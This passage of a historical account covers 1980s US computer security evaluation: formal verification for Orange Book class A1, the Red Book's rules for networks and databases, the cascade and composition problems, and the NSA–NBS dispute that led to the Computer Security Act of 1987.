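Some people who built verification tools thought that a proof about the design was worth very little without one about the code. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore had created the theorem prover that SRI used in its early work. In a 1985 complaint quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger, they argued that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until somebody shows that the running program implements that design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and the Defense Department's standard "nonsense".

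Peter Neumann of SRI defended the standard. He argued that a proof about the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, so specialists should look for design flaws first. He also thought proving everything from the hardware up was unrealistic, because by the time the center had evaluated one version, the manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead.

The figures for code proof support Neumann. The estimate of two to six verified lines a day came from the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. The largest kernel intended for A1 had almost 50,000 executable statements. If each statement took as long as a line, one specialist would have needed 8,000 to 25,000 working days to verify it, or roughly 33 to 100 years. Fewer than 200 people had the necessary training.

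Neumann's argument was about what to prove first, and it gave buyers no reason to assume that the code matched the design. Boyer and Moore were right to identify this as a problem. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that the early A1 projects tended to separate the proof from the programming. The value of the proof therefore depended partly on how closely the provers and programmers worked together, which varied a good deal between projects.

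### The three approved tools

An A1 developer had to use a verification system from the center's Endorsed Tools List, which had three entries:

- Gypsy, by Donald Good at the University of Texas at Austin, which the Encrypted Packet Interface project used for its code proof.
- The Hierarchical Development Methodology, by SRI.
- The Formal Development Methodology, by the System Development Corporation (SDC).

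SRI's method came out of the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), a project begun in 1973 to design an entire operating system that could be proved secure. The designers divided the system into a hierarchy of modules and wrote a 400-page formal specification. They put considerable effort into showing that the most detailed specification obeyed the security model but made much less progress with the code, and in their 1980 report they suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

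Government agencies interested in computer security had supported the tools' development, but the center's endorsement brought new burdens. The center required developers to convert each endorsed tool to run on its Multics system, just as other researchers were moving to stand-alone computers. Endorsed tools also became subject to export controls, and some theorem provers were classed as auxiliary military equipment. Stephen Walker, who had made verification the main technical priority of his Computer Security Initiative, compared the tools to oak trees and the center's requirements to vines growing up around them. He complained that the center used up everybody's energy on conversions and then restricted who could see the results.

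### Honeywell's SCOMP

The Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) received the first A1 rating in 1985. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, ten times the number of instructions in Mitre's demonstration kernel. Another 10,000 lines of trusted software, written in C, ran outside the kernel.

People at Honeywell still had to do many parts of the "machine-checked" proof by hand. According to a 1985 account of the project, which MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, the tools were often very slow and couldn't completely process a complex specification, and many areas required "tedious hand analysis". A mistake in a hand-checked step could invalidate the conclusion, even if the tools had checked every other step correctly.

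This kind of proof could not be applied to some of the trusted software. Schaefer gives the example of a scheduler, the program that decides which other program runs next. If it has information about programs at only one security level, it will schedule poorly and slow the whole machine. If it has information about programs at every level, the order in which it runs the Unclassified ones may depend on what the Top Secret ones are doing. A Trojan horse could exploit that dependence as a covert channel, even if the scheduler worked exactly as specified.

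SCOMP had several such programs, which its designers called "non-kernel security-related" processes. Schaefer says nobody could directly verify them against the rules on information flow, in SCOMP or in the other kernels of the time. He gives this as one reason people in the field began calling such systems "trusted" instead of "secure".

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never recovered its costs. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with a B3 rating. Honeywell therefore did no more formal work and aimed for B3. Lipner found that BAE Systems was still selling an updated version of the design in 2014, under the name STOP-OS.

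### BLACKER and the lessons of Autodin II

SDC had a bad start with formal methods on Autodin II, a planned Defense Department network that could carry traffic at several classifications. In late 1976 the department awarded the contract to a team led by Western Union that included SDC. The team proposed a security kernel with formal verification, but the department's request for proposals hadn't adequately defined either term, and the parties went to court over the meaning of "formal specification".

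SDC first had its specialists write formal specifications and hand them to the programmers, who treated them as code and couldn't understand them. It then gave the whole job to skilled mathematicians. The programmers finished first and had departed from the design, so the mathematicians ended up deriving the specification from the code. A specification written that late can't keep design flaws out of the product. Autodin II passed its security certification two and a half years late, and the department cancelled it in 1982 in favor of a network that relied on encryption.

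SDC organized its next large project differently. In 1984 it began BLACKER, a set of devices to protect the Defense Data Network. The programmers took classes in the formal notation, and the formal specialists learned the programming tools. The specialists also had to check all the design documents and later the code, so the people who best understood the proof read the code itself. This partly answered Boyer and Moore, although it wasn't a code proof. Clark Weissman, one of the developers, said that the team wrote and proved each specification an average of about three times before it had the right amount of detail.

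The proof covered BLACKER's access rules but not its encryption functions, which its security also depended on. The devices had to encrypt messages as well as keep classifications apart, and SDC at first considered a formal policy for both. But it had no example of a formal specification for encryption equipment that anyone had put into practice, and it concluded that A1 didn't require one. It therefore used the Bell–LaPadula model for the access rules alone. These rules were also awkward to apply, since it isn't always clear what counts as a subject or an object in a network.

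MacKenzie and Pottinger report that BLACKER received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Their source appears to be Weissman rather than a published evaluation report. Outsiders couldn't easily check the work, because SDC kept the specifications of the whole system unclassified but for official use only, while those of the individual devices were classified Secret or higher. Weissman presented a paper on BLACKER in 1988 but couldn't publish it until 1992, because the government withdrew its permission.

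It is therefore uncertain whether Lipner's table of Orange Book evaluations includes BLACKER. He counts four evaluations at A1 between 1984 and 1998, out of about 75 in all, but the table gives only classes and years. It also counts a product again each time the center evaluated a new version, so the four evaluations may cover fewer than four products. Later versions of SCOMP completed several evaluations in the 1990s, but these are probably among the five that Lipner counts at B3, since Honeywell had stopped aiming for A1.

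### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation tried to reach A1 without asking customers to give up their existing software. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a virtual-machine monitor for Digital's VAX computers. One VAX could run several virtual machines at once, each with a standard Digital operating system (VMS or ULTRIX-32) and its usual applications. The monitor isolated the virtual machines from one another and controlled any sharing of sensitive data between them.

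The VAX processor was not well suited to running a virtual machine monitor. A monitor normally lets an operating system run inside a virtual machine until the system attempts an instruction that affects the real machine's protection. The processor then interrupts the system and gives control to the monitor, which handles the instruction. But several VAX instructions could reveal or affect protected information without causing this interruption.

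The VAX also had four levels of hardware privilege, called rings, and an operating system in a virtual machine was designed to run on a machine with all four. The kernel needed the most privileged ring for itself, so the developers had to fit four virtual rings into the remaining three. They did this partly in software and partly by changing the microcode, the built-in instructions that determine how a processor carries out each operation.

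An earlier test of a similar product had shown why the hardware mattered so much. Schaefer recalls that in the early 1970s a team with members from SDC gained full control of IBM's VM/370, a small and well-structured monitor. In many cases the security flaws were in the design of IBM's hardware, and VM/370 had reproduced them faithfully. A proof that the monitor correctly imitated the hardware would not have revealed those flaws.

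Digital also tried to stop anyone from planting a flaw during development. Only members of the kernel group could enter the laboratory where they worked. The development computer was in a second locked room inside the laboratory, and a key-card system controlled both doors. The computer had no connection to the company's internal network.

Digital conceived the project in 1981, finished a feasibility study in 1982 and had a research prototype running in 1984. Full testing at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the formal top-level specification would have been more than 12,000 lines long, but Digital never finished it.

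The developers reported that the tests at customers' sites were highly successful and that the kernel was capable of earning an A1 rating. The second claim is hard to accept without qualification, because A1 required the specification that they hadn't completed. Lipner, who managed the group, later admitted that it never achieved "ideal coupling" between the formal work and the development of the system. Digital might well have met the A1 requirements with more time, but the center never had the chance to decide whether to grant the rating.

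Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner made the decision and said that an unprofitable product would have been worse for the company than no product. Some of his colleagues believed that there were enough potential users. He had several reasons for doubting it:

- The VAX models that the kernel ran on were near the end of their commercial life, and were slow and expensive compared with Digital's latest machines.
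- To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in a building, and potential users had complained.
- Digital would have been selling a time-sharing system when most customers had moved to workstations.
- American export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

Digital had plans to deal with these problems but didn't expect sales to repay the cost. It did apply some of what it had learned to its next processor family, Alpha, whose designers included support for virtual machines from the beginning. More than twenty years after the cancellation, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) drew lessons from the project on access control, layering, keeping a kernel small and verifying it.

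### McLean's System Z

All these proofs assumed that the formal model described security well. In 1979 Roger Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel that precisely followed such a model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory challenged the assumption behind that claim with an imaginary computer called System Z.

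System Z starts in a secure state. Whenever anybody makes a request, it lowers the level of every subject and every object to the lowest level there is. Suppose that it holds a Top Secret war plan and that a clerk with a Confidential clearance asks to open some unrelated file. Everything on the system, including the clerk and the war plan, becomes Unclassified. For every subject *s* and object *o*:

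level(*s*) = level(*o*)

Both Bell–LaPadula rules now allow every access, because equal levels satisfy both level(*s*) ≥ level(*o*) and level(*s*) ≤ level(*o*). The new state and every later one are therefore secure by the model's definition. Since the system also started in a secure state, System Z counts as secure under the Basic Security Theorem, even though the clerk can read the war plan.

The example works because the two rules compare labels as they are at a given moment and don't govern how labels change. They keep information from flowing downwards only as long as nobody changes the labels improperly. A defender of the model can answer that a designer must also specify who may change a label and when, and that no competent evaluator would approve System Z's policy. This is a reasonable defense of the rated products, since evaluators examined each product's model and didn't rely on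 the theorem alone, but anyone who makes it concedes that the theorem can't establish that a system is secure in the ordinary sense. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether System Z refutes the model.

Trusted subjects, the programs that a designer exempts from the write rule, caused a related difficulty. According to Lipner, researchers in the 1980s found that systems were unusable without exceptions to the model, but that the exceptions undermined its soundness. The Naval Research Laboratory had tried a system based on the model for military electronic mail. Users found it almost unusable, and it was difficult to operate securely when messages of different classifications kept arriving.

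Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI had proposed a different definition of security, called noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. System Z fails this test because what the clerk sees after the change depends on what somebody with a Top Secret clearance wrote earlier. The file lock fails too, because the uncleared program's write succeeds or fails depending on whether the Top Secret program has opened the file. The definition therefore covers covert channels, which developers who used the Bell–LaPadula model had to search for separately.

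Honeywell was the first to use noninterference on a real system, in LOCK, the government-funded project that aimed to go beyond A1. LOCK put the reference monitor in separate hardware that could be added to various computers. Noninterference is a stronger definition of security, but it is also harder to satisfy. If two groups share a processor, a heavy load from one will delay the other, and any user with a clock can notice the delay. To rule that out completely, a designer has to give up much of the flexibility of time-sharing, for instance by assigning each group a fixed share of the processor whether it needs it or not.

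## Networks, databases and the problem of combining evaluated parts

An Orange Book rating described one product, but by the mid-1980s few buyers used a product by itself. They connected machines from several manufacturers and ran databases on their operating systems. A site might link an A1 system to two B2 systems and install an unrated database on one of them. Nobody could tell from the separate ratings how well the combined system would protect a Top Secret file.

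The National Computer Security Center addressed the problem in two volumes of the Rainbow Series. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), or Red Book, applied the Orange Book's criteria to networks. The *Trusted Database Management System Interpretation* (1991) applied them to databases and other shared software, such as electronic mail. The second volume took almost five years and three drafts. Even then, the center acknowledged that there were no widely accepted methods for dividing an evaluation into parts and combining the results.

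### One trusted computing base for a whole network

The Red Book treats a network as one large system with a single trusted computing base (TCB), divided among the machines. The center called the part inside any one machine a partition. Some machines need no partition, and a partition doesn't have to do everything a complete TCB does. It might only collect audit records.

Suppose a user on machine A wants a file on machine B. A sends the user's identity to B, and B starts a process to act for that user. B's kernel then uses information stored on B to decide whether the process may read the file. No process on A can directly access B's memory. Every access therefore takes place within one machine and is checked by that machine's kernel, so the kernels together check every access in the network.

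Each requirement applied to the network as a whole, and the National Computer Security Center gave two examples to show why checking each machine separately wouldn't work. In the first, two machines may each attach the correct label to every file they send and pass their own checks, but if they encode "Secret" differently, the network fails to keep labels accurate. The center therefore required uniform labeling throughout a network at B1 and above. In the second, each machine runs at a single level and can't handle labels, but trusted interface units control the traffic between the machines, so the network can keep several levels apart.

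The Red Book also covered some matters that critics had found missing from the Orange Book. The maker of a network had to state whether the network enforced secrecy, integrity or both, and the center recognized that integrity was often at least as important as secrecy in a network. A separate part dealt with services such as protection against denial of service and transmission errors. The center usually rated these services as none, minimum, fair or good, because it didn't think they suited the detailed evaluation used for the classes.

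### Rating a component for the job it does

Many network devices do only one job. A packet switch forwards messages between computers and has no users to log in, so as a standalone product it couldn't have reached even C1. The Red Book let the center rate such a device for the functions it did provide:

| Component type | What it provides | Classes available |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mandatory access control | B1 to A1 |
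| D | Discretionary access control | C1 to C2+ |
| I | Identification of users | C1 to C2 |
| A | Audit | C2 to C2+ |

A component could combine these functions in any of 15 ways. The new C2+ rating covered discretionary control or audit that had B3's features, such as exclusion lists or alarms, but not its high assurance.

Under the rules for connecting components, two M-components that exchanged data at several levels had to use the same labeling method and the same range of levels on the connection. The combination then got the lower of their two classes for mandatory control. In one of the center's examples, an A1 packet switch connects several B2 computers and some C2 computers that each run at a single level, and the network's class is B2.

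The rules were looser when the components did different jobs. An A1 M-component combined with a C2 D-component received a B2 rating, because the requirements for discretionary control don't change between C2 and B2. With a C2+ D-component, the combination received an A1. An A1 rating could therefore depend on a formal proof for the mandatory rules and much weaker evidence for the discretionary ones. Schaefer later wished that the Orange Book had stated this priority for mandatory control, which the center had built into these ratings.

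The change could have helped KVM, the virtual-machine monitor that would have received a D because its kernel couldn't tell individual users apart. Under the Red Book, evaluators could analyse a virtual-machine monitor on one computer as a network. The center could then have rated KVM as an M-component and relied on the operating systems inside the virtual machines for the other functions. Gemini Computers, where Roger Schell worked when he helped write the Red Book, later earned an A1 rating for an M-component.

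### The cascade problem

Some networks were too mixed for a single rating. If a network consists of two A1 systems and two B2 systems, the lowest-class rule makes it B2, which understates the trustworthiness of the connection between the A1 systems. Different organizations might also have built and approved the parts. For such networks, the Red Book relied on accreditation ranges. The official responsible for each system set the range of security levels it could handle, and a system could send information only to a system whose range included the information's level or a higher one.

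This rule stops a system from sending Top Secret data straight to a system approved only for Secret. It doesn't stop an attacker who breaks into several systems in turn. In the center's example, system A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. The two systems exchange Secret data. The Yellow Book's risk index gives these results for an open environment, where applications may contain hostile code:

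| System | Most sensitive data | Lowest clearance | Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Top Secret (5) | Secret (3) | 5 − 3 = 2 | B2 |
| B alone | Secret (3) | Confidential (2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | B1 |
| A and B connected | Top Secret (5) | Confidential (2) | 5 − 2 = 3 | B3 |

Suppose system A is rated B2 and system B is rated B1, so each is good enough for its own site. An attacker defeats A's controls and relabels a Top Secret file as Secret. A sends the file to B, which the rule allows. The attacker then defeats B's controls and relabels the file as Confidential, and a user with a Confidential clearance can read it. A single system with that range of data and users would need a B3 rating, but the attacker only had to defeat a B2 system and a B1 system.

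The center gave no general credit for the extra difficulty an attacker might face in breaking into two systems rather than one, so a long chain of B2 systems would still have counted as B2. It did allow officials to disregard a path if the two attacks were unlikely to be coordinated, for instance because the systems had no software or users in common. That exception seems reasonable, but it depends on somebody knowing all the software and users on both systems.

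#### Finding the paths

The simplest test for a cascade problem compares the accreditation ranges of every pair of systems. There is no cascade problem if, in every pair, the two ranges have no level in common or one range lies inside the other. A and B fail this test because they share Secret but each also has a level the other lacks.

The test also gives false alarms, so the center defined a more exact condition. Consider every path by which data at level *s* could reach a user whose clearance is only *u*. Some systems on the path merely pass the data along, while others would have to lower its level. At least one system of the second kind must be strong enough for the whole gap:

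highest class among the systems that lower the level ≥ class required for *s* and *u*

In the example, the highest class on the path is B2 and the required class is B3, so the network fails. If both sites were closed environments, the Yellow Book would require only B2 and the same network would pass.

The Red Book also has a procedure that an official could carry out on paper. For each class, the official groups systems of that class or lower that can pass data to one another. The official then checks whether the Yellow Book would allow a single system of that class to hold the group's most sensitive data and serve its least-cleared user. At B2, systems A and B form a group that ranges from Top Secret to Confidential, which fails the check. The center said it had found this procedure largely by trial and error and other methods might be just as good. Researchers later developed several algorithms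 for the task, and Spinellis compared the most important ones.

#### What it costs to correct them

The site in the example has several ways to remove the path, each with a different cost:

- It can replace A or B with a B3 system. A, already at B2, is the nearer of the two, but few products ever earned a B3 or A1 rating, and the site might find no suitable one.
- It can let data flow only from B to A. Top Secret data then can't reach B, but B can't receive acknowledgements and doesn't know whether its messages arrived.
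- It can require a Secret clearance for everyone who uses B. The risk index for the connected systems falls to 2, and A's B2 rating is enough. The site has to pay for the investigations and exclude anyone who fails.
- It can disconnect the systems.

If B only relays A's messages to a third system, A can encrypt them so that B never handles readable Top Secret data. Encryption doesn't help here, because A and B have to read each other's Secret files.

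In 1993 J. D. Horton and colleagues showed that a computer can find cascade paths quickly, but that finding the cheapest set of changes to correct them is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast on large networks. A network with 20 connections, each of which can be kept or cut, has about a million combinations to consider, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

### Putting a database on a rated operating system

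A database raises a similar problem on a single machine. It controls access to tables and rows, while the operating system below it controls access to files. If the center had already evaluated the operating system, neither its manufacturer nor the database's wanted to pay for a second evaluation when a database was added.

The 1991 interpretation dealt with this by dividing the TCB into layers, called TCB subsets. Each subset enforces its own part of the security policy and has to meet the three conditions for a reference monitor with respect to that part. The operating system might enforce the mandatory rules for files, for example, and the database might enforce discretionary rules for tables. Evaluators could examine the database without reopening the evaluation of the operating system if the product met six conditions:

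1. The developer identifies the proposed subsets.
2. The developer assigns every part of the security policy to a subset.
3. Each subset includes all the trusted subjects for its policy, meaning the programs exempt from its rules.
4. The developer describes how the subsets depend on one another.
5. The subsets run in separate protected areas, so that the database can't alter the operating system.
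6. The lower subset gives the upper one the support it needs to meet the reference monitor conditions, for example by stopping other programs from changing the database's code.

The third condition has the greatest effect on how a developer builds a database. Suppose a table lists military flights, and some rows are Secret and others Top Secret. The developer can store the two kinds of row in separate files and run the database as an ordinary program at the user's level. When a user with a Secret clearance asks for the table, the operating system blocks access to the Top Secret file, whatever the database does. A bug in the database might show this user a Secret row that they shouldn't see, but it can't show them a Top Secret one. The mandatory controls are still entirely in the operating system, so its evaluation remains valid.

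Alternatively, the developer can keep all the rows in one file and let the database control who sees each row. This avoids assembling a table from several files, but the database now handles both levels at once and needs an exemption from the write rule, which makes it a trusted subject for the operating system's mandatory policy. Under the third condition, it belongs in the same subset as the operating system's mandatory controls, so the evaluators can no longer treat their evaluation of those controls as finished.

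Even a product that met all six conditions needed some examination as a whole. The National Computer Security Center distinguished local requirements, which evaluators could check in one subset, from global ones, which they couldn't. Some checks have to cover both layers, as with auditing. The operating system may record only that the database opened a file, while the database records which clerk asked for which row. An administrator investigating a leak may need to match the two records.

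### Two secure systems that leak when connected

The algebra behind the Bell–LaPadula rules still holds when two systems that follow them are connected. If both ends of the connection use the same labels, information still can't move to a lower level through ordinary reads and writes. The National Computer Security Center therefore had some basis for saying that its rules gave a "strong guarantee" that a network would enforce the mandatory policy.

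Covert channels are more difficult. The center had developers look for them in each M-component separately, on the assumption that "all covert channels in the network occur in an M-Component". Three months before the Red Book appeared, Daryl McCullough of Odyssey Research Associates had published a result showing that two systems can each satisfy a reasonable definition of security while their combination doesn't, which casts doubt on this approach.

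His definition extended noninterference to systems that behave partly at random. It requires that nothing an uncleared observer sees lets them rule out any possible sequence of Top Secret inputs.

In a simplified version of McCullough's example, systems A and B each receive Top Secret messages and send a random number of Top Secret messages of their own. When a stop signal arrives, each system publicly announces whether the total number of messages it has received and sent is odd or even.

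Each system is secure by itself. Suppose A announces "odd". It may have received three messages and sent an even number, or received four and sent an odd number. Since the observer doesn't know how many A sent, the announcement reveals nothing about how many it received.

Now connect them so that A sends its messages only to B, B sends its messages only to A, and both obey the same stop signal. Outside users can still send Top Secret messages to A. Let *x* be the number of messages from outside, *a* the number from A to B, and *b* the number from B to A, and assume that messages arrive at once:

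A's total = *x* + *a* + *b*

B's total = *a* + *b*

A's total − B's total = *x*

If three messages come from outside while A sends four and B sends two, then A's total is 9 and B's is 6, so A announces "odd" and B announces "even". Because the announcements differ, the observer knows that *x*, the number of outside messages, is odd. The random messages no longer hide this, because both systems count the same ones. A Trojan horse with access to Top Secret data can therefore send A one message to signal a 1 and two messages to signal a 0.

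Some evaluators might have caught this leak. Both announcements depend on Top Secret activity, and a cautious flow-analysis tool would flag that dependence in each system before anyone connected them. But the tool would be rejecting systems that are secure by themselves, and a developer who had proved that the announcements reveal nothing would have a good argument for overruling it.

### Properties that survive connection

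McCullough proposed a stricter property, called restrictiveness, which a network has if every system in it does. Roughly, a Top Secret input must not change how the system responds to uncleared users from then on. System B fails this test because, if a Top Secret message arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send another message to hide it, so its announcement changes. B passed the weaker test only because it might have sent a different number of messages earlier.

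Other researchers looked for properties that were easier to meet. In 1988 Dale Johnson and Javier Thayer described forward correctability, a somewhat weaker property that also still holds when systems that have it are connected. Separability, which John McLean analysed in 1994, does too, but it requires Top Secret and uncleared activities to be completely independent. A Top Secret user therefore can't read an Unclassified file, although the Bell–LaPadula rules allow this.

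McLean also found that properties of this kind usually hold when information passes through systems in one direction, but may fail when each system's output affects the other, as with A and B. They can also fail when developers turn an abstract design into a more detailed one. This is awkward for class A1, whose proof covered the design but not the code. A program can follow its specification and still lose the property, for example if the specification permits a random choice but the code always picks the same option.

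### The dispute over publication

Some of the center's own experts, including Schaefer, had opposed publishing either interpretation. Schaefer describes the controversy as sometimes divisive. The opponents argued that people knew far less about building multilevel networks and databases than about building a single trusted operating system. The Orange Book had at least drawn on a decade of experimental kernels.

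In 1989 Schaefer, William Barker and Charles Pfleeger presented the argument at a security conference in a paper called "Tea and I: an Allergy". The title puns on TNI, the abbreviation for the Trusted Network Interpretation. Schaefer describes the paper as a "somewhat disguised" counterexample to a network architecture that complied with the interpretation at A1.

The National Computer Security Center's later publications lend some support to the critics. Its *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* revised the advice on connecting separately approved systems but left the question of how to compose a trusted system from evaluated components to future publications. The Red Book had already set out rules for doing this and for rating the result as high as class A1.

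The case for publishing was strongest for the cascade problem. Sites were going to connect their systems with or without guidance, and an official who knew only the separate ratings could easily approve the network in the example. The warning required only the risk index and a list of connections, not a theory of composition. The center could have published it without also offering A1 ratings for combinations of components.

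## The dispute between NSA and NIST over computer security

The center that published these criteria belonged to the NSA, an intelligence agency that broke foreign codes and protected the government's classified communications. The main alternative to the NSA was the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a civilian bureau in the Commerce Department that advised federal agencies on buying computers. Congress renamed it the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988.

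Manufacturers had reason to care which agency evaluated their products. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe two cultures inside the NSA. One, communications security (COMSEC), had developed the secretive, closely controlled way of buying encryption equipment that Stephen Walker wanted to avoid. Secrecy made sense for COMSEC because an enemy who learned even the general design of an encryption device could use that knowledge to attack it. COMSEC also had great prestige from its successes in the Second World War.

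Computer security, or COMPUSEC, was newer and ranked lower in the agency. It relied on academics, who needed to publish. Many of its early practitioners hoped to prove that a system was secure, and the NSA officer George Jelen argued that secrecy would add nothing to a provably impenetrable system. This argument weakened somewhat when developers found that they couldn't remove every covert channel, since a list of the remaining ones would be useful to a spy.

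The NSA's secrecy would also make it hard to persuade manufacturers to change their products. Researchers with NSA grants couldn't name the agency as their source of funds, and its staff normally couldn't say where they worked when they attended technical meetings.

### Walker's plan for a civilian center

Walker had worked at the NSA before he moved to ARPA. He first suggested a separately managed computer security office inside the NSA, but the idea failed. Early in 1980 he began circulating a more ambitious plan for a center that would serve the whole federal government. The Commerce and Defense Departments would both pay for it, and the NBS might house it.

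In August 1980 Walker explained the plan to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman. As Walker recalled thirteen years later, Inman listened quietly until Walker mentioned the NBS, then pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." He threatened to go to the President. But he soon became conciliatory, asked what had happened to the earlier proposal and offered to support a center inside the NSA. He also accepted Walker's condition that the center would not operate like COMSEC.

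Walker didn't know that Inman had already settled the outcome with Walker's own boss, Assistant Secretary of Defense Gerald Dineen. MacKenzie and Pottinger nevertheless credit Walker with keeping the new center apart from the COMSEC organization. The 1982 directive that formally established the center called it "a separate and unique entity within the NSA", but the separation was temporary.

The compromise gave manufacturers an evaluator they could talk to, but the NSA still controlled what the center released. The report on Multics, for example, was restricted.

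### The 1984 directive

The center's original job was to serve the Defense Department. President Reagan gave the NSA a much wider role on 17 September 1984 with National Security Decision Directive 145, or NSDD-145. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), to use its full title, made several changes:

- The Secretary of Defense became responsible for carrying out security policy for computers and telecommunications across the government.
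- The NSA's director became "National Manager", with authority to approve all security standards, techniques and equipment in this field.
- The NSA would run a central technical center to evaluate and certify systems.
- The NBS could issue security standards only with the approval of a steering group. The members included the Secretaries of State, Treasury and Defense, but not the Secretary of Commerce, whose department ran the NBS.

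The directive also covered unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. The concern was that individually harmless facts could reveal secrets when combined. For example, a list of fuel deliveries might be unclassified, but a year of such lists could show where the military was preparing to operate.

Agency heads had to carry out the standards issued under the directive. In principle, a standard could have required every civilian department to use products rated by the NSA. But the NSA couldn't examine another agency's facilities without permission from the head of that agency, and private companies would receive only encouragement, advice and help.

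Civilian agencies needed help with computer security. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. In the GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), officials described the directive as a positive step towards a policy framework.

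GAO witnesses warned that agencies might not know whose rules to follow. Existing laws, especially the Brooks Act of 1965, had already given civilian officials responsibility for federal computer standards. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology recorded other objections in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), its report on the bill that followed. Representative Jack Brooks, who wrote the 1965 law, said the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Representative Dan Glickman objected that the White House could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a regulation a national security directive.

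Supporters replied that the review had taken nearly a year and that all agencies had been welcome at the meetings. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the largest civilian department, told Congress that he hadn't seen the directive or had any part in it.

### "Sensitive but unclassified" information

The quarrel grew in October 1986, when the steering group, chaired by the President's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under the directive. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986) required executive agencies and their contractors to protect unclassified information if its loss or disclosure could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests".

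The last phrase made the policy much broader than the directive. The policy covered economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and technological information, among other kinds. A crop forecast with no connection to national security could now count as sensitive. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of the NBS, told Congress that the definition covered all data that anyone would spend money on.

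The policy gave the NSA less power than some critics believed. The head of each agency decided what was sensitive, taking into account the NSA's guidance on what adversaries were targeting, and the NSA helped to assess and protect systems when asked. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a later account by a privacy group, described the policy as extending the NSA's authority over computers outside the government. The policy applied to contractors, but it made the agencies, rather than the NSA, responsible for them.

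The policy didn't mention commercial databases, but database companies still had reason to worry. The House committee noted that some federal officials had recently shown interest in restricting or monitoring the use of NEXIS, a large collection of news and other public information, and its legal counterpart, LEXIS. Jack Simpson, president of Mead Data Central, which sold access to NEXIS, feared that the government would restrict what the company could offer. He argued that no "magical transformation" occurred when somebody put unclassified information into a computer.

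Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union testified that because the NSA had no public charter, citizens would have no way to overturn its decisions about sensitive information. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers feared restrictions on the exchange of scientific and technical work. BankAmerica complained that the NSA planned to stop certifying the Data Encryption Standard, a method published by the NBS that banks used to protect money transfers.

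Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy on 16 March 1987 after negotiating with the House committees in charge of Glickman's bill. NSDD-145 itself remained in force.

### The Computer Security Act

Glickman had introduced that bill, H.R. 145, in January 1987. It gave the NBS responsibility for standards to protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers.

Donald Latham, who had signed the Orange Book as a Defense Department standard, and Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's new director, opposed the change. They said the NSA and the Defense Department already did this work well. Odom told Congress that the bill would "essentially build a duplication", with one program for civilian agencies and another for the military. Latham added that the steering group at the top of the NSDD-145 structure consisted of civilians from the cabinet departments.

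The concern about expertise was serious because the center had struggled to hire experienced evaluators, and a second center would have competed for the same few people. Kammer supported the bill but admitted that the NSA had technical skills that the NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. He suggested that other agencies could pay the NBS for its services to enlarge its budget for the work. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to military and private customers, found the NSA more pragmatic and methodical than the NBS.

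But the GAO pointed out in testimony in February 1987 that under the bill the NBS could make full use of the NSA's expertise while keeping final authority. The bill required the NBS to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines where it judged them suitable for civilian agencies, and let it write its own where it did not. Kammer thought this would prevent conflict between the two agencies, which he said had worked well together so far.

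There was also a technical reason for separate standards. The Orange Book mostly dealt with disclosure, but investigators who testified to the committee were more worried about employees who used government computers to commit fraud. The bill required the NBS to address fraud, misuse and improper changes to data as well as disclosure.

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which became law on 8 January 1988, made the NBS responsible for computer security standards, with the NSA giving technical advice and assistance "where appropriate". The Secretary of Commerce could make the standards compulsory. The President could reject or change them, but couldn't delegate that power and had to notify Congress.

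The division didn't simply follow the line between military and civilian agencies. The table applies the House committee's explanation of the bill to some typical federal systems:

| System | Under the NBS's security standards? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A database of classified intelligence | No | Separate rules already covered classified information |
| A computer that holds classified data only on some days but always follows the rules for it | No | A second set of rules would have been less strict |
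| An unclassified computer built into a weapon | No | The law exempted systems critical to military missions |
| The Army's unclassified payroll | Yes | The exemption left out routine administration |
| A civilian agency's tax records | Yes | The information was sensitive but unclassified |

An agency could still adopt stricter standards than the compulsory ones. The Army, for example, could require an Orange Book rating for any product used for its payroll, as long as the product also met the civilian standards.

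According to the committee, the bill cancelled the authority over systems with unclassified information that NSDD-145 had granted. The bill did not apply to the private sector, but the committee expected the civilian standards to have a strong influence there and asked the NBS to consider how they would affect American manufacturers' ability to compete abroad.

### The 1989 memorandum

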